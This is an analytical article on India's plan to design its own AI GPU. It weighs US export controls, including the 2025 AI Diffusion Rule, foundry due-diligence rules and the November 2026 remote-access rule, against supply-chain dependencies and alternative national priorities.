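In October 1985 the US government refused to let India buy a supercomputer because it feared India would use the machine for nuclear research and defence. It later approved the sale of a less powerful Cray computer for weather forecasting.

C-DAC, which India founded in response, got around the refusal by linking many British processors in its PARAM 8000 computer of 1991. India could then build the computer itself but still needed a foreign company for the chips. Turning to a supplier in another country helps less today because TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make AI chips with American machines and software, and US export rules also apply to that technology abroad.

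The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 caused a more recent scare by putting India in a middle group, below 18 favoured allies and above embargoed countries such as China. American experts attributed this to India's closeness to Russia and to doubts about how well it controlled technology, according to Business Standard's *US restrictions on exports of AI chips likely to hurt India*.

Newspapers gave India's limit as 1,700, 50,000 or 320,000 GPUs. All three figures correspond to parts of the rule, which mainly limited computing power and not the number of chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. The unit was total processing performance (TPP):

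TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Rubin's is 17,500 × 8, or 140,000.

| Who could buy | Limit in TPP | In H100s | In Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 190 |
| The whole country, 2025 to 2027, with ordinary licences | 790 million | 50,000 | 5,600 |
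| One specially approved company, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 36,000 |

The limit of 50,000 covered all three years, not each year as Mint reported. It would have allowed fewer chips as each generation became faster. India's shared pool of more than 45,000 GPUs would have used most of the national allowance if they were all H100s, and India could not have reached Vaishnaw's goal of 200,000 without special approvals.

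However, the rule never restricted a purchase. The US government issued it on 15 January 2025 and announced on 13 May that it would be withdrawn, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Most companies would not have had to comply until 15 May, so Mint's account of four months of limited access is too strong. The rule still showed Indian officials that the US could limit access to chips, and one told Mint that this was when India began to think seriously about developing its own.

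### What US rules mean for India in late 2026

The US government formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. In its place, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which exports of these chips now need a licence. India is not one of them, so its companies can generally import Nvidia's GPUs without a licence.

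One new control does apply in India. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s or 86 Rubins (little more than one rack). The control can also cover chips already in place if the data centre later takes on such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Pravda.Ru's *US Semiconductor Export Controls Unlikely to Disrupt India's AI Infrastructure* reports that Krishnan said the restrictions do not extend to Indian data centres, but this is true only of those that don't rent much computing power to Chinese companies.

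Relations between the Indian and US governments have improved since the Diffusion Rule. In a joint statement in February 2026, they said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. That month India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Both are political declarations, and neither prevents the US from changing its export rules.

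The US could do so quickly, because the November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the government might want to look at other markets later. He did not name India in that remark, and the five countries are listed because of chips or computing power that reached China. India can probably best avoid a similar listing by policing its own data centres well.

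### How the US treats an Indian design at a foreign foundry

The Diffusion Rule, which alarmed officials, matters less for India's own GPU than a companion rule that is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) targets companies that order AI chips from a foundry and secretly pass them on to China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working together to restrict China's access to advanced computing.

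Under this rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip at 16 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. A designer can overcome this presumption if the US government puts it on a list of approved designers. It can also do so as an "authorised" designer if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a friendly country in group A:1 or A:5. An authorised designer must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to the US government every quarter.

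India should qualify for the second route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) added it to group A:5, and the bureau put it in A:1 at the same time. By contrast, Israeli designers cannot become authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

But authorised status is temporary. After 31 December 2026, a designer can keep it for only 180 days, and only if it has applied for a place on the approved list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). A designer that applied on the last day would keep it until the end of June 2027. C-DAC has to tape out by about the end of November 2027 to have a working chip in mid-2028. By then it would need a place on the approved list, or the foundry would need a US licence to ship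 the chips.

The November 2026 rule made this requirement stricter. A foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to send a restricted chip anywhere, including India, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. So an Indian company can buy Rubin GPUs from Nvidia without a licence today, but from mid-2027 C-DAC might need one to receive a slower chip of its own design.

The original list of 33 approved chip designers included no Indian companies. The US government considers an applicant's export record, its end users and its ability to prevent diversion. A new designer can apply if it has credible plans to make chips, but C-DAC's work on chips for defence may lead to extra questions. A rejected company can still apply for licences. India's good relations with the US make approval plausible, but a chip meant to reduce dependence on the US would still need US permission to be made.

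The foundry can overcome the presumption for a small chip by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule closed this route only for designers linked to certain countries, and India is not one of them. C-DAC's test chips, and perhaps its desktop version, could therefore go ahead, but a chip comparable to the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, could not use this route.

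Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the US also kept its worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Such a rule lets the US control a product that a foreign company makes entirely abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The control still applies once the chip is on an Indian board or in an Indian server.

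### The supply chain, link by link

The table assumes that India designs a large AI chip and a foreign foundry makes it. A government that can stop supply has not necessarily threatened to do so.

| Link | Main suppliers | Who could stop supply | Would a stockpile or second source help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | RISC-V International, a Swiss association | Practically nobody, since the standard is public | India needs only a copy |
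| Design IP | Synopsys, Cadence and Rambus (US), Arm (UK) | US, UK | Partly. India could keep using blocks it had licensed, but many fit only one foundry's process |
| EDA tools | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, run from the US) | US | Little. Licences expire, and new processes need new versions |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | US, Taiwan, South Korea, and the Netherlands through ASML's machines | A stock of finished chips would help for several years. A second foundry would not escape US rules |
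| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | US, South Korea | A stock would help if it matched the design. A chip without HBM would avoid the problem |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | US, Taiwan | Yes, if an Indian plant learned to do it |
| Servers | VVDN, Kaynes and Avalon in India, with foreign CPUs and network chips | US, for those chips | Yes. India could store spare parts and use CPUs from several companies |

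The instruction set is the only part of the supply chain that is already secure. RISC-V is a published standard, so no government can withdraw it, although American politicians have proposed limits on cooperation with China over it.

Design IP is more exposed to export controls. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful Neoverse cores to the Chinese company Alibaba because it did not expect the US and Britain to approve the export. C-DAC chose these V-series cores for AUM, its supercomputer CPU. India has access to them only because the US and British governments treat it differently from China.

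Chip-design software, known as EDA tools, may be the hardest foreign dependence to remove. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers to stop selling to China without a licence, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. If the US did the same to India, a team in the middle of physical layout could lose months. In ThePrint's *Lack of an indigenous GPU is a stumbling block to India’s AI*, Bibhudatta Sahoo of the National Institute of Technology, Rourkela, says that open-source tools such as OpenROAD are not yet good enough for advanced nodes, and he wants India to invest in its own tools. Open tools can already handle simple chips at older nodes, so this investment is reasonable as an aim for the 2030s, but it would not help with a 2 nm chip in 2028.

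A second manufacturer would protect India from some disruptions but not others. If an earthquake or a Chinese blockade cut off Taiwan, India could move its design to Samsung, though the design would need a new layout. If the US banned advanced chips for India, Samsung would have to obey the same ban as TSMC. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes the US controls on HBM that began in December 2024. Those controls target China, but they show that the US can restrict sales of memory made in South Korea.

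A stockpile would protect against either danger, because chips already in India would keep running. India could start stockpiling Nvidia's chips now, but a reserve of Indian chips would be cheaper. At the manufacturing cost of $5,000 assumed earlier, 50,000 Indian chips would cost $250 million, compared with $1.25 billion for Nvidia GPUs at $25,000 each. If each Indian chip did only a third of the work of an Nvidia GPU, India would need 150,000 of them, at a cost of $750 million, and three times as much room to install them.

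### What India would gain by designing the chip

The clearest gain is that no foreign company could withdraw the design. Nvidia decides which chips it makes, how long it supports them and who gets them first. If India owned the design, it could order another batch years later, change the number formats to suit its models, or move to a different foundry. Using design blocks licensed from other companies would weaken this control, since each licence has its own conditions.

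India could also inspect its own GPU's design for hidden functions. This is becoming more relevant because US senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to prevent diversion, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Indian engineers can see only part of a foreign GPU's software and almost none of its circuits, but they could search the logic code of an Indian GPU for anything that reports the chip's location or disables it.

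Even then, the inspection would have gaps. Suppliers often deliver licensed blocks encrypted or as a finished layout, and someone at the foundry could in principle alter the masks. To check for altered masks, engineers would have to strip sample chips layer by layer and compare images with the layout. That is slow at 2 nm and destroys the samples, so India would still have to trust the foundry for the chips it used.

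The engineers' skills might stay useful for longer than the chip. A team that had taken one large processor through layout, tape-out and testing would make fewer mistakes on the next, even if the first arrived late. But many of its members could get better-paid jobs at Nvidia's or AMD's Indian offices, so the government would have to follow the first chip with a second to keep them.

It is harder to judge how much bargaining power an Indian GPU would give India. The US allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to China in December 2025, reportedly in part because officials thought Huawei was already offering comparable systems. This suggests that having a domestic alternative can help a country get export controls relaxed. But Huawei has its chips made in China, at a foundry that the US has failed to shut down. The US could block an Indian chip made at TSMC along with Nvidia's, so it would have much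 less reason to relax its controls for India. An Indian GPU might still help India negotiate a lower price with Nvidia.

### The case for a national GPU

In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Mint and other reporters that the absence of import limits "does not mean that we will not build our own technologies". He said India needed its own chip for AI tasks that handle highly sensitive data, which it wants to keep in the country. India could also keep that data at home by running Nvidia's GPUs in an Indian data centre, so his argument depends on how much the government fears hidden functions in foreign chips. That risk seems remote for most public services but is a serious consideration for defence.

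Ajai Chowdhry, a co-founder of the technology company HCL and of the industry body Epic Foundation, wants India to own GPU patents because American companies own almost all of today's chips. Patents would give India something to trade in licensing disputes and reduce the royalties an Indian company pays. But a patent only lets its owner stop others from using an invention. TSMC could still refuse to make the chip, and US export rules apply whoever holds the patent.

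Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, worries about back doors and told Mint that dependence on China could leave security cameras and industrial equipment vulnerable. This is a good reason to make Indian chips for cameras, which a 28 nm fab could produce, but a weak reason to make GPUs, since India buys those from American companies. Chandak also hopes to sell an Indian GPU to the rest of the world. If the chip were powerful enough to be restricted, India would need US licences to export it to many of the 45 or so countries on the American lists.

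In Agarwal's *The sovereign AI race* (2025), Nitin Mittal, who leads Deloitte's AI business worldwide, describes 2025 to 2030 as a chance for India to use its design talent, but warns that its lack of advanced fabs, HBM and advanced packaging could later hold it back. If he is right, a GPU design would mainly be a first step, and India would have to spend far more on the rest of the supply chain before its chip supply was secure.

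### The case for other priorities

NITI Aayog offers the most detailed alternative, although its roadmap partly supports the project. NITI Aayog is cautious about advanced fabs, but it wants India to lead in designing AI chips and to create more than 100 advanced designs and other pieces of intellectual property by 2035. C-DAC's plan to design the GPU in India and manufacture it abroad fits this advice fairly well.

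Unlike the GPU's supporters, the roadmap seeks security by making other countries depend on India. India imports 90–95% of the chips it uses, and even if it met NITI Aayog's ambitious targets, it would make only 15–25% of its own supply by 2030 and 35–50% by 2035. The roadmap therefore proposes that India become one of the top three countries for chip packaging and the leading supplier of silicon carbide and gallium nitride, two materials for power and radio chips. A country that relied on Indian packaging would be more reluctant to cut off India's chip supply.

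This would be slow and expensive. NITI Aayog estimates that the whole programme needs $135–180 billion over ten years, with at least a third from the government. C-DAC's target budget of $200 million for the GPU is tiny by comparison, so India can afford to try both. But experienced chip engineers are scarcer than money, and the GPU would compete with other projects for them.

The roadmap also includes one fab for nodes between 14 nm and 7 nm, intended for strategic needs rather than volume production. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, used a 7 nm process, so India could make a respectable inference chip at such a fab. But the fab is in the long-term part of the plan, six to ten years away, and would still need foreign machines.

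Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, has long argued that no country can control the whole semiconductor supply chain. He has proposed that India work with the other members of the Quad (the United States, Japan and Australia), which would give it access to tools and factories it couldn't build alone for decades. One objection is that partnership did not bring India equal treatment under the Diffusion Rule, which limited India's access to AI chips but not Japan's or Australia's. However, India received lighter treatment under the November 2026 rule without having its own GPU.

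Buying from several companies is cheaper still, and India already does it. Agarwal reports that the IndiaAI Mission had obtained about 34,000 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Intel by August 2025. Having more suppliers can lower prices and ease shortages, but these four are all American, so a US export ban would cut off all of them. India could also buy from South Korea's FuriosaAI, though TSMC makes its chips and the same US rules can apply to them.

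Others would put applications first. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, said in 2024 that India should leave building giant language models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on smaller models and practical uses. His reasoning about models extends to chips, since a translation app is equally useful to a farmer whoever designed the processor. The counterargument is that successful applications make India more dependent on the chips that run them. An export ban would do far more harm once hospitals and pension offices relied on those applications every day.

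Smaller inference chips would address some of the concerns on both sides. A 28 nm chip with ordinary memory could run a 3-billion-parameter model, and the US presumption about advanced chips would not apply to it. From about 2029, Tata's fab at Dholera could make the chip and an Indian plant could package it. India would still import the EDA tools, the fab's machines and the memory, but it could stockpile the memory, and the machines would keep working for some time after a ban. C-DAC's 2 nm chip could run much larger models, but each new batch would need a foreign foundry and quite possibly a US licence.
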